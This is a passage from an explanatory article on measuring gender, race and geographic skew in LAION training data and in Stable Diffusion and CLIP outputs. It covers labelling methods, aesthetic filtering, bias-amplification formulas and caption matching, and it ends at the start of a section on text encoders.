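Girrbach and colleagues made the most complete count so far by labelling the people in LAION-400M, the dataset Rombach and colleagues used to train their 2021 model. They then tested how well the counts predicted the gender skew of later models.

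### Labelling 200 million people

LAION distributes links, not pictures, and the pages behind the links disappear over time. Girrbach and colleagues' copy dates from September 2022 and holds 375.7 million pairs, about 91% of the original. They labelled gender in four steps:

1. A detection program, YOLO11, drew a box around each person it found. They set its confidence threshold low so that it would miss few people, and it produced 276.8 million boxes.
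2. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size programs no longer matched human labels reliably. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures.
3. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers kept 100,000 of these as training examples and required all three models to agree, except in some of the mixed cases.
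4. They trained a classifier on the examples and ran it on every box.

For race and ethnicity, they used seven groups and started from boxes whose captions contained a related word, such as the name of a country. They kept a box only if the three models agreed with each other and with the caption. This left 33.5% of the boxes found through words for Black people, but only 2.7% of those found through words for Latino people. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from a small, unusually recognisable share of the boxes and may miss people who look less typical.

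On examples held back for testing, the classifiers were right 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race. These examples had also passed the agreement test, so they were easier to classify than ordinary web pictures. On two datasets with human labels, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

Two people also labelled 648 of the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

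$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa was 0.638 and 0.654, respectively). If the eight labels, including "unclear", were equally common, these values would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of the pictures. The two people often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, so their agreement is a low standard for judging the classifier.

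Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three workers label each person in part of Google's Conceptual Captions, and the workers' agreement on ethnicity was only 0.41. Girrbach and colleagues attribute their higher figure to balancing their 648 pictures across the classifier's labels.

Gender was much easier to classify. In the human check, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the reviewers judged that too little of the person was visible.

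### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the people in LAION-400M were labelled as men and 35% as women, so men made up 55% of those given either label. Gupta and Brown found a much larger imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of occupations, where 77% of the people were men. The overall share of men in the training data is therefore a poor guide to what a model draws for a particular word.

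White people were the largest labelled racial group, at about 28% of all people, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest. The classifier labelled more than half of all people as unclear, so White people made up more than half of those with a racial label. Their true share may be higher, because on the test examples the classifier wrongly labelled White people as unclear more often than it did people from other groups. But its scores for "Black" and "unclear" also tended to rise together, so it may miss some Black people too.

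Garcia and colleagues' hand labels show larger gaps in a different dataset. Of the 35,347 people labeled, 63.6% were men, 35.1% were women and 62.5% were White. Activities also differed by gender. 42.8% of the women were posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5.1% of the women were playing sports, compared with 26.9% of the men. A model trained on these pictures could learn to present women and men differently.

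The captions in LAION-400M add associations of their own. Girrbach and colleagues searched them for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief" and "terrorist", and calculated how far each group's share in those pictures differed from its usual share:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share in pictures with a crime word}}{\text{usual share}} - 1$$

A group whose share of the people rose from 10% to 15% would score +50%. Men scored +57%, Black people +51% and Middle Eastern people +206%. Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people scored between +13% and +20%, while White and East Asian people both scored −22%.

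These changes are relative, and the large one for Middle Eastern people is measured from a small starting share. A caption containing "terrorist" may also accompany a picture of victims, soldiers or a politician. The word list includes "battery", which would also match captions about phones. A model can still learn these associations, because it is trained on the word and the face together and cannot distinguish a suspect from a bystander.

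More general measures of tone followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. However, captions for pictures of women scored higher for hate speech, and many of the highest-scoring ones were sexually explicit.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics that go with each group. They had a vision-language model describe every person, then calculated the pointwise mutual information between a group $i$ and a topic $t$:

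$$\text{PMI}(i,t) = \log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

The result is above zero when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Weapons and the military were among the top topics for Middle Eastern men, markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. The model that wrote the descriptions may have added its own stereotypes, so these topics are weaker evidence than the original captions.

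### Where the pictures come from

The dataset is also skewed by country. Among pictures that contained a person and whose caption named a country, the United States (603,457) and India (601,939) had the most, followed by France and China. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had few pictures relative to their populations. The count matched country names and adjectives, so a caption about French doors would count towards France.

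*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful method to identify the countries that captions refer to. The captions covered 20 common subjects, such as houses, cars and wedding dresses, and came from three datasets, including Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. A language model picked out place names, looked up possible matches in a geographical database and chose the country, so it could tell Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts. On 5,000 hand-labelled LAION captions, about 91% of the countries it identified were correct, and it found about 93% of the countries the captions referred to.

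Of the pictures with a known location, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. A country's frequency correlated with the size of its economy, with a coefficient of 0.82. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share rose to 26.4%.

These figures fit the American defaults that *Exposing Blindspots* found, but they don't fully explain them. In the English part of Re-LAION, 55.1% of captions named no place, and neither did 83% of those for kitchens. These captions most resemble a prompt without a country, but the method can't show where their pictures come from.

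Basu and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.3 to generate 250 pictures for each combination of subject and country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India", and compared them with training pictures that had short captions. The training pictures were 2.7 times as varied, measured by the effective number of different pictures. The generated cars for India looked old and dilapidated, while the training pictures showed many kinds of car.

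The training data contained the variety missing from the output, so a lack of examples alone can't explain the gap. Framing may explain part of it, because the model tended to draw close-ups while web pictures show their subjects in many settings. The comparison of Indian cars also uses a few examples rather than a count.

### Predicting the output from the counts

Girrbach and colleagues used labels for the whole dataset to test whether words that appear mostly with women in the data also produce mostly women in the output. They took social categories such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner" from two published lists and kept the 2,617 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions.

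For each category, the researchers found all captions containing the word, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the category. They kept pictures with exactly one person of clear gender, stopping once they had kept 100 or generated 500. This gave the share of women in the data, $x$, and in the output, $y$, for every category.

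Finally, they fitted a straight line, $\hat y = a + bx$, and calculated how much of the variation in the output it accounted for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average share of women in the output. An $R^2$ of 1 means every category lies on the line, and 0 means the line predicts no better than the average. $R^2$ was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4.

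They ran a similar test on versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M itself. CLIP doesn't draw pictures, so they measured how much closer a word $c$ was to pictures of women, $F$, than to pictures of men, $M$:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

The cosine is high when CLIP assigns similar numbers to the word and the picture. For one widely used CLIP model, $R^2$ was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M and as low as 0.57 with pictures from other sources. Eleven other CLIP models showed the same pattern.

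### What "60 to 70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias in the models. This percentage refers to variation between categories, such as when a model draws many women for some words and few for others. The counts predict most of that variation, but this doesn't mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias.

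$R^2$ doesn't measure whether the model copies, amplifies or reduces the skew in its training data. Suppose women make up 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the training pictures for five jobs. One model might draw 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% women, doubling each job's distance from 50%. Another might draw 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which is 20 points lower than the training share in every job. A straight line relates training share to output share perfectly for both models, so $R^2$ would be 1 for each.

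The real results show signs of both patterns. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the true relationship is an S-shaped curve, with the model pushing moderate skews in the data towards all men or all women. Many categories that appeared mostly with women in the training data still produced mostly men. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, because the points are widely scattered around either one.

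The data and the model can also share a strong bias and still correlate weakly. Of the 59 crime words frequent enough to test, 58 leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP, yet the correlation between the two was low. Almost every word leaned the same way, so there was little variation to predict.

An $R^2$ of 0.64 also allows large errors on single words. If the share of women in the output had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across categories, the typical error of the fitted line would be 18 points. A researcher studying lawyers therefore needs the figures for that occupation, not an estimate from the line.

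The correlation also doesn't show how the pattern got into the model. If the unpublished pictures that OpenAI used to train the text encoder also linked nurses with women, counts in LAION would predict both the bias that came from the encoder and the bias that came from the denoising network.

The counts come from LAION-400M, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to be similar. The CLIP models' training data matches the counted data more closely, yet their $R^2$ was in the same range, so the mismatch probably had little effect on the results.

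A similar test for race was inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White. The result can't be extended to skin tone or culture. It also isn't direct evidence about style, since every prompt began "A picture of a". A researcher could use the labels for a first test of style by comparing captions that contain both "attorney" and "portrait" with captions that contain "attorney" alone. Rarer pairs, such as "Baroque" and "lawyer", may have too few pictures for this comparison.

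### What the line misses

The other 30–40% of the variation has several sources, and the study doesn't separate them.

Some of the mismatch between the training data and the output is noise. With 100 generated pictures per category, the share of women in the output has a standard error of at most about 5 points. The error in the training data can be larger, because each category needed at least 100 captions, but some of the captioned pictures may not show people. If only 25 of them each showed people of a single gender, the standard error would be about 10 points. Words with several meanings also add error, since a caption about a sailor suit counts towards "sailor".

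The labels may have the opposite effect and make the fit look better than it is. InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that labelled the training data, also labelled the generated pictures, so any bias in how it classifies gender could affect both sets of labels in the same way.

Indirect associations are another source of bias. A rare word such as "millwright" may seldom appear with a person but often appear near "machinery" and "mechanic", which are associated with men. The model could then draw men for "millwright" even if the few millwrights in the data were women. Counting how often a word appears with men or women misses these indirect associations, which Girrbach and colleagues consider the most promising place to look for a better prediction.

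The remaining 36% includes effects of the model itself, such as amplification by the network or the sampler. It also includes the difference between short prompts and the longer captions used for the counts, which can look like amplification. The size of each share is unknown, so the full 36% can't be attributed to the model.

### How the aesthetic filter changes the data

Well over half of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training steps used pictures that a program had scored as attractive, a stage that version 1.1 lacked. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* model card, version 1.1 trained for 431,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B and a high-resolution subset. Version 1.2 continued for 515,000 steps on pictures with a predicted "aesthetics score" above 5, and version 1.4 added another 225,000 on a similar set.

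The program described in *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) predicts how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It is a linear model that uses the numbers CLIP produces for a picture and ignores the caption. Schuhmann chose it over more complex versions because its rankings looked best to him, although some of the others had predicted the ratings slightly better. A threshold of 5 kept 600 million of 2.37 billion pictures with English captions, or about a quarter.

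The scores reflect the tastes of a narrow group. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the training ratings through code, documentation and an unlisted video. About 60% of the rated pictures were photographs from an English-language competition site. Most of the others were AI-generated and rated by 294 enthusiasts.

Taylor and colleagues also audited the scores. Among pictures that scored at least 4.5, they compared the captions of those above and below 6.5. Captions that mentioned women were more common above 6.5 than expected by chance, while captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. They then scored pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and WikiArt. The table shows some of the results, with percentages calculated from their counts.

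| Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Metropolitan Museum* | | |
| European paintings | 5.73 | 1.5% |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 0.2% |
| Asian art | 4.93 | 0.2% |
| Africa, ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic art | 4.56 | 0% |
| *WikiArt* | | |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 5.05 | 0.1% |
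| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0% |

The audit's main comparisons use a threshold of 6.5, which is much stricter than the threshold of 5 used for Stable Diffusion. Only 625,000 pictures in LAION-5B score at least 6.5, about a thousandth of the number that score at least 5. The median scores are more useful for judging Stable Diffusion's filter. At a threshold of 5, more than half of the European paintings would pass, but fewer than half of the Asian, Islamic and African works would. Most of the Cubist and Pop Art pictures in WikiArt would also pass, so the filter probably narrowed the range of cultures more than the range of Western painting styles.

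Part of the gap between cultures comes from differences in the kinds of objects in each collection. The museum's Islamic and African collections contain many bowls, carvings and textiles, and European sculpture and decorative arts also had a low median (4.72). For a user who asks for "Islamic art", the effect may be the same whether the cause is culture or object type, because the model was trained on fewer examples either way.

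The result for women is also limited because it is based on words in captions, so it leaves out pictures of women whose captions say only "lawyer". If the filter does favour pictures of women at a threshold of 5, it can't explain why Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws too few women in most occupations. It could still increase a difference in how women and men are presented if the extra pictures are mostly posed portraits.

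Other audits suggest that the program doesn't simply give certain faces higher scores. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the lightness of the skin in photographs of 210 real people. The originals scored highest, and both lighter and darker versions scored lower. Changing the background by the same amount lowered scores about as much, so the drop seemed to come from the editing and not the skin tone. On faces made by Stable Diffusion XL, the same test wrongly suggested a strong preference for darker skin.

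*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found no clear pattern in how the program scored different facial features, although five models trained on which pictures people prefer favoured attractive faces. A picture the filter rates as "attractive" is therefore not the same as a picture of an attractive person.

Neither study measured which people's photographs the filter removes. Real photographs of different groups also differ in lighting, setting and camera, which Xu's method held constant by design. Taylor and colleagues describe the score as closer to a measure of photorealism, which fits Xu's results. If so, the filter would affect groups mainly through the kinds of pictures they appear in.

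In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise the scores of its pictures. When they did this with the aesthetic score and SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, pictures of women became sexually explicit more often than pictures of men. They warn that using such scores to select training data also biases the selection. That is plausible, but searching for the highest score is a much stronger form of selection than keeping every picture that scores above 5.

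The unfiltered counts predicted the pattern across categories about equally well for versions 1.1 and 1.4, but the nearly equal $R^2$ values don't rule out an effect of the filter. If the filtered stage had added 10 points to the share of women in every category, $R^2$ would not have changed. Comparing the two models' shares directly would be more informative, though version 1.4 also trained for longer. A cleaner test would run the aesthetic program on LAION-400M and use the existing labels to compare the people in images scoring above and below 5.

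### When the data are undisclosed

None of these counts is possible for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux. Taylor and colleagues suggest that criticism of LAION and lawsuits over its contents have made developers more cautious about disclosure.

An outsider can measure a skew in these models' output but can't tell whether it exceeds the skew in the training data. Outsiders also can't check whether the developer used an aesthetic filter, what the threshold was, or which groups lost the most pictures to it. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they can't find out how many synthetic pictures were in the training data or which generator made them.

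Public datasets can serve as a rough substitute for private ones. Twelve of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three datasets that Basu and colleagues studied. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M, a Google dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a mix of people similar to LAION's. A private dataset collected from the web probably has the same broad imbalances, but Basu and colleagues say they don't know how far their findings apply to closed datasets. Heavy filtering or rewritten captions could also change the figures for any particular word.

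A researcher could also test whether LAION counts predict the output of a newer model. Even if they did, the model might have learned from different data, since nurses, for example, are mostly women in the labour market and in many kinds of pictures. If the counts predicted the output poorly, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the developer had changed the data, the captions or the training method. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty without releasing the pictures, by publishing each group's share of the pictures for common caption words before and after filtering.

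## Comparing the model with its data on equal terms

Counts in LAION predict which words produce mostly pictures of men or mostly pictures of women, but they don't show whether the model exaggerates the skew in its data. To find out, a researcher has to compare the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in the matching training pictures. The result depends heavily on which training pictures count as matching.

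### A formula for amplification

Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification as the distance from 50% in the generated pictures minus the distance from 50% in the training pictures. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures of an occupation and $T$ is the percentage in the training pictures, then

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive result means that the model exaggerates the skew, and a negative one means that it reduces it.

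Suppose women appear in 10% of a model's pictures of engineers and in 25% of the training pictures whose captions contain "engineer". The model then amplifies the imbalance by 15 points. But if women appear in only 10% of the training pictures whose captions contain "engineer" and don't mention gender, comparing the model with that subset gives an amplification of zero, although the model and its output haven't changed.

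The two training shares can easily differ this much. Suppose 100 training pictures show 25 women and 75 men, and the captions mention gender for 20 of the women and 30 of the men. Removing the pictures with those captions leaves 5 women and 45 men, so the share of women falls from 25% to 10%.

These engineer figures are only an illustration. In the real data, women made up 20.6% of the training pictures of engineers and between 0% and 2.6% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt, so the amplification was 18 to 21 percentage points before any matching.

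The formula limits the score for occupations that are already lopsided in the training data. Women made up 88.8% of the training pictures of nurses and 100% of the generated ones. The score is only 11.2 points, even though the generated pictures included no men.

Both sets of pictures also need labels from the same classifier. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two face-analysis programs on the same 79,902 faces from LAION-5B. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of them as men, and DeepFace more than 70%. If a researcher used FairFace for the data and DeepFace for the output, a model that copied its data perfectly would seem to amplify the skew by about 10 percentage points.

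Girrbach and colleagues measured the share of men in LAION-400M with their own classifier, while Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to measure it in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of occupations. Part of the gap between the two shares may come from this difference in tools.

Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label both the training images and the generated images. In a check of 200 images, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view of human reviewers.

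### Matching the captions to the prompts

For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures from each of the four prompts they used for attorneys, with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. From the training data, they took 500 random captions that contained the occupation's name. On average, version 1.4 amplified the skew by 12.57 points.

They then kept the generated pictures and narrowed the training pictures in two ways:

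- They removed captions with explicit signs of gender, such as "woman", "his" or a first name that a program recognised as male or female. This left an average of 202 of the 500 captions per occupation.
- They replaced the random captions with the 500 that were most similar to the prompt, called its nearest neighbours. To measure similarity they used SBERT, a language network that is separate from Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The average similarity to the prompt rose from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 is the maximum.

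The table gives the average amplification in points. The first five columns of figures are for version 1.4.

| Training captions | "Face of" | "Portrait photo" | "Smiling" | "At work" | Average | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
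| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

With both restrictions, about two thirds of the original amplification disappeared in version 1.4, and slightly more in version 1.5.

For the word "president", the first comparison counted a difference between two kinds of president as amplification. It used random captions containing the word, including some about the presidents of a cricket board, a business association and Planned Parenthood. For the prompt "A photo of the face of a president", however, the model generated national leaders, often American ones. The captions nearest to the prompt were also mostly about world leaders, so using them corrects this mismatch.

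### Why captions mention gender unevenly

Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics explicitly indicated gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in all the sampled training pictures. Removing 68% of the women and 30% of the men roughly halves that share, to about 9%. For the "face of" prompt, which gave 1.6% women, amplification falls from 16 percentage points to about 7.

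Matching the training captions to the prompt doesn't always narrow the gap between the model and its data. For "A photo of a mechanic at work", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew 35.3% women, twice the share in all the training pictures of mechanics and about four times the share in those whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

Across all 62 occupations, captions were less likely to mention that someone was a woman when the occupation had more women. The correlation is moderate (−0.46), so the pattern doesn't apply equally to every occupation. The program that recognised first names works less well for names from outside Europe, so some gendered captions probably stayed in the set that was supposed to have none.

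Objects seem to follow a similar rule. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) asked 12 image generators for 100 common things without specifying details such as shape or colour. The pictures were often nearly uniform in these details, with 98% of the cookies round in one example. They trace this partly to training captions that leave the detail out. A caption for a round cookie can say "cookie", while one for a star-shaped cookie is more likely to mention the shape. If so, the plain word is paired mostly with round cookies, just as "mechanic" is paired mostly with men.

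### Using the training captions as prompts

In another test, Seshadri and colleagues left the training pictures unchanged and used the captions of those pictures as prompts, generating ten pictures from each caption. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

More than half of the captions revealed the person's gender, which makes that figure less impressive. For those captions, the model drew the right gender 98.4% of the time. The captions without gender words are a better test, and the average for them was 2.05 points.

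With the same model and the same training pictures for comparison, short prompts gave an amplification of 8.66 points and full captions gave 2.05. So about three quarters of the amplification came from using short prompts instead of full captions. Captions contain details such as clothing, places and activities, and some of these hint at gender without stating it ("muscular bearded athlete").

To check whether the model had memorised the captions and their pictures, Seshadri and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the captions. Amplification was 0.69 points across all the paraphrases and 2.49 points across those without gender words, so memorising exact captions can't explain the result.

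### What remains after matching

Even with both restrictions, an average of 4.35 points of amplification remained. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the remaining amplification for each prompt. It could for "face of" and "smiling", but not for "portrait photo" or "at work".

The remainders for "smiling" (3.06 points) and "at work" (4.05 points) are close, so the test may have missed a small effect for "smiling". "Portrait photo" is the clear exception, because half of its amplification remained. Nobody has explained why, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the denoising network, the text encoder and the sampler, any of which could contribute.

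An average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. With "at work" and all the captions, amplification was +29.6 points for senators and −29.8 for managers, so the two nearly cancel out in the average.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Seshadri and colleagues left out of their average any occupation that had mostly men in the training pictures and mostly women in the generated ones, or the reverse. In version 1.4, nine occupations switched majority under all four prompts. Assistants, athletes, authors and reporters went from mostly men to mostly women, while dentists, graphic designers, painters, supervisors and tutors went from mostly women to mostly men.

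Other occupations changed direction under only some of the prompts. Judging by the published shares, the 10.24-point average for "face of" covers 48 of the 62 occupations, and the average for "at work" covers only 42. Many of the largest changes were in the excluded occupations. Under "face of", their share of women differed from the training share by 30 points on average, compared with 12 points for the included occupations. The share of women among surgeons, for example, rose from 30.2% in the training data to 82.5% in the generated images.

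Putting these occupations back would raise the "face of" average only slightly, to about 10.8 points. The formula ignores direction, so it counts the 52-point change for surgeons as 12.7 points, whereas the simple difference $G - T$ would count the whole change.

Gendered captions are also a poor explanation for the gap between the model and its training data for surgeons. If captions mention gender more often for women surgeons than for men, removing those captions would push the share of women in the training data below 30% and widen the gap. Using only the training images with captions closest to the prompt might close the gap, if most surgeons' faces on the web come from a different kind of picture, but the published averages don't show this for individual occupations.

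The sample of training images is also only an approximation of what the model was trained on. Seshadri and colleagues sampled captions from the English part of LAION-5B without applying the aesthetic filter. Taylor and colleagues found that, at a stricter threshold than the one used for Stable Diffusion, this filter favours images whose captions mention women. If it also does so at Stable Diffusion's threshold, the model was trained on a higher proportion of women than the sample suggests, and it amplified the skew towards men by more than the published figures show.

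### What the matching means for users

Matching changes the explanation of a skew, but it doesn't change the images the model generates. Someone who types "engineer" and gets 10% women still sees fewer women than the 25% in the example's training data. The rest of the women engineers are mostly in images captioned "female engineer", which the user didn't type.

The right comparison therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. The matched captions are the fairer test of whether the network learned its data accurately, because training teaches it which pictures go with which captions. All the captions are the better baseline for checking whether users see the variety the developer collected.

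Matched captions are also an imperfect test of the network, because training pictures captioned "female engineer" can affect what the model draws for "engineer". The size of this effect would have to be measured, for example by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the gendered captions.

If the mismatch between captions and prompts causes much of the skew, developers could reduce it by rewriting the captions to look more like real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend.

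### Choosing training pictures by their appearance

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LAION-5B. They generated 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation. To find matching training pictures, they ignored the captions and used CLIP to score how well each LAION picture fitted the same prompt. They kept the pictures that scored above 0.27, about 1.8 million in all, and used FairFace to label both these and the generated pictures.

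The model amplified the skew for 56% of the occupations, matched it to within 4 points for 22%, and reduced it for 22%. For coaches it matched the data, and for designers it reduced the skew. Some of these results could be due to chance, because with 250 pictures the sampling error alone can reach 6 points. On average, though, the generated pictures were further from equal shares than the training pictures, both for occupations with mostly men and for those with mostly women.

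These mixed results resemble the unmatched results of Seshadri and colleagues more than their averages suggest. Under the same 4-point rule, their published shares for the same prompt in version 1.4 show amplification for 36 occupations, a match with the data for 7, a smaller skew for 5 and a skew in the opposite direction for 14. Amplification was the most common result in both studies, at a little under 60% of occupations.

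The two methods can still give different results for the training data. Friedrich and colleagues found almost equal numbers of men and women among the training pictures of teachers, while the pictures with "teacher" in the caption showed 63% women. The studies also used different gender classifiers, so the selection of pictures may not be the only cause of the difference.

Each way of choosing pictures has its own errors. A search by caption misses a picture of a firefighter captioned "our hero at the station", and includes pictures whose captions use the search word in another sense. A search by appearance finds the firefighter picture and can favour close-up faces like those in the prompt. But it also includes a picture of a woman captioned "female firefighter", so the mismatch between captions and prompts remains, which can make amplification look larger than it is.

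CLIP's own bias can have the opposite effect. In a separate test, Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP placed pictures of men closer to pictures of engineering, and pictures of women closer to pictures of caregiving. A picture of a woman engineer might therefore score too low to be included. The training pictures would then look more skewed than they are, which would hide some of the amplification. Friedrich and colleagues chose a low threshold to limit this problem but warn that CLIP's bias may still affect their results.

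Researchers could settle the difference by running both searches for the same occupations, labeling all the pictures with one classifier, and checking by hand which pictures each search missed.

### Amplification without any text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence from these two studies inconclusive. They avoided the search for matching pictures by training their own diffusion models on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity faces labeled for 40 attributes. The models received no text and used no guidance. The team used the same classifier to compare 10,000 generated pictures with real ones from CelebA.

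For clear-cut attributes, such as "male" and "eyeglasses", the shares in the generated and real pictures differed by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that come in degrees, such as "young" and "smiling", the average difference was 3.25 points. The pattern was similar for a set of fashion photographs, with average differences of 0.98 points for clear-cut attributes and 4.73 points for those that come in degrees.

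Much of this split comes from the classifier. Many faces are close to its threshold between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in the pictures changes how it labels many of them. Few faces are close to its threshold between men and women, so the same change affects hardly any of those labels. A comparison of skin tone or age could therefore show a sizeable shift when the pictures have barely changed.

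The small differences for "male" suggest that learning to remove noise doesn't amplify a gender skew by itself. That fits the argument about captions, since there were no captions to mismatch. Guidance could still play a role, and Zhang and colleagues suspect it affects bias because it makes pictures less varied. However, their models worked directly on pixels and learned from a tidy collection of celebrity faces, and a smaller version of the same model had larger shifts. The result may therefore not hold for every diffusion model, or for one trained on billions of web pictures.

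### The comparison that style prompts need

The fair comparison for images generated from a style prompt is with the training pictures whose captions name that style. For example, if a model draws mostly women for "a Rococo painting of a person", the relevant figure is the share of women among training pictures with "Rococo" in the caption. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

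In their StyleGender study, Riccio and colleagues came closest to comparing a model with its data on equal terms, but they used WikiArt paintings instead of training pictures as their baseline, and their prompts specified each person's gender.

One of their results resembles the effect of full captions on occupations. The average PixelSGA score was closer to the paintings' average when the prompts described a real painting than when they were short. The greater variety of the detailed prompts could also explain this, so it is only a hint that short style prompts lead the model to exaggerate, as short occupation prompts do.

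A direct test is possible with Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, whose training pictures are known. It should measure how much the style word changes the share of women in the output, then subtract the change in the data:

$$D = (G_{\text{style}} - G_{\text{plain}}) - (T_{\text{style}} - T_{\text{plain}})$$

As an invented example, suppose women make up 30% of the people the model draws for "a painting of a person" and 70% for "a Rococo painting of a person". In the training data, women make up 35% of the people in pictures whose captions contain "painting" but no style word, and 60% of those whose captions contain "Rococo". The style word raises the share of women by 40 points in the output and 25 in the data, so $D$ is 15 points. With 400 pictures in each of the four sets, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6 to 24 points.

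If $D$ were zero, the style word would add only the skew of its own training pictures. The formula keeps the direction of each change, so it also works for a style that shifts the majority from men to women.

The "Rococo" pictures should include photographs of people in Rococo costumes, because the model learned the word from them as well. A researcher should also apply the aesthetic filter first, because it removes a larger share of some artists' work than of others'. Taylor and colleagues found that all 170 paintings by Antoine Blanchard in their sample scored at least 6, so all of them would pass the threshold of 5 used for Stable Diffusion. Salvador Dalí's works had a median score of only 5.17, which suggests that many of them would fail.

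Captions for art are a further problem because titles such as "Portrait of a Lady" often state the sitter's gender. Removing every caption that does so could leave too few pictures to count. Removing them might also matter less than it does for mechanics. If captions mention gender for 80% of the women and 80% of the men, removing those captions leaves the share of women unchanged. The researcher should therefore first count how often the captions for each style mention men and women.

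The number of available pictures limits how specific the test can be. In the part of LAION that Somepalli and colleagues searched, each style tag had only about 130 pictures on average. The full English set is much larger, so its "Rococo" pictures probably show enough people for the test, but there may be very few whose captions also say "lawyer". For those pictures, a researcher could use the existing captions as prompts and compare each generated picture with its original.

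## Testing what the text encoder and hidden instructions add

If a model adds a skew that isn't in its training pictures, the text encoder, the denoising network or the sampler could be the cause. The text encoder is the easiest to test alone because it runs before any picture is generated. In Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, every picture made from a given prompt uses the same encoded prompt, called the text embedding.

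To test the encoder, a researcher encodes a neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", together with its "female doctor" and "male doctor" versions. The usual measure of how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The researcher then generates images from all three prompts with the same starting noise and checks whether the neutral images are closer to the same side as the neutral embedding was.

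### From "person" to picture

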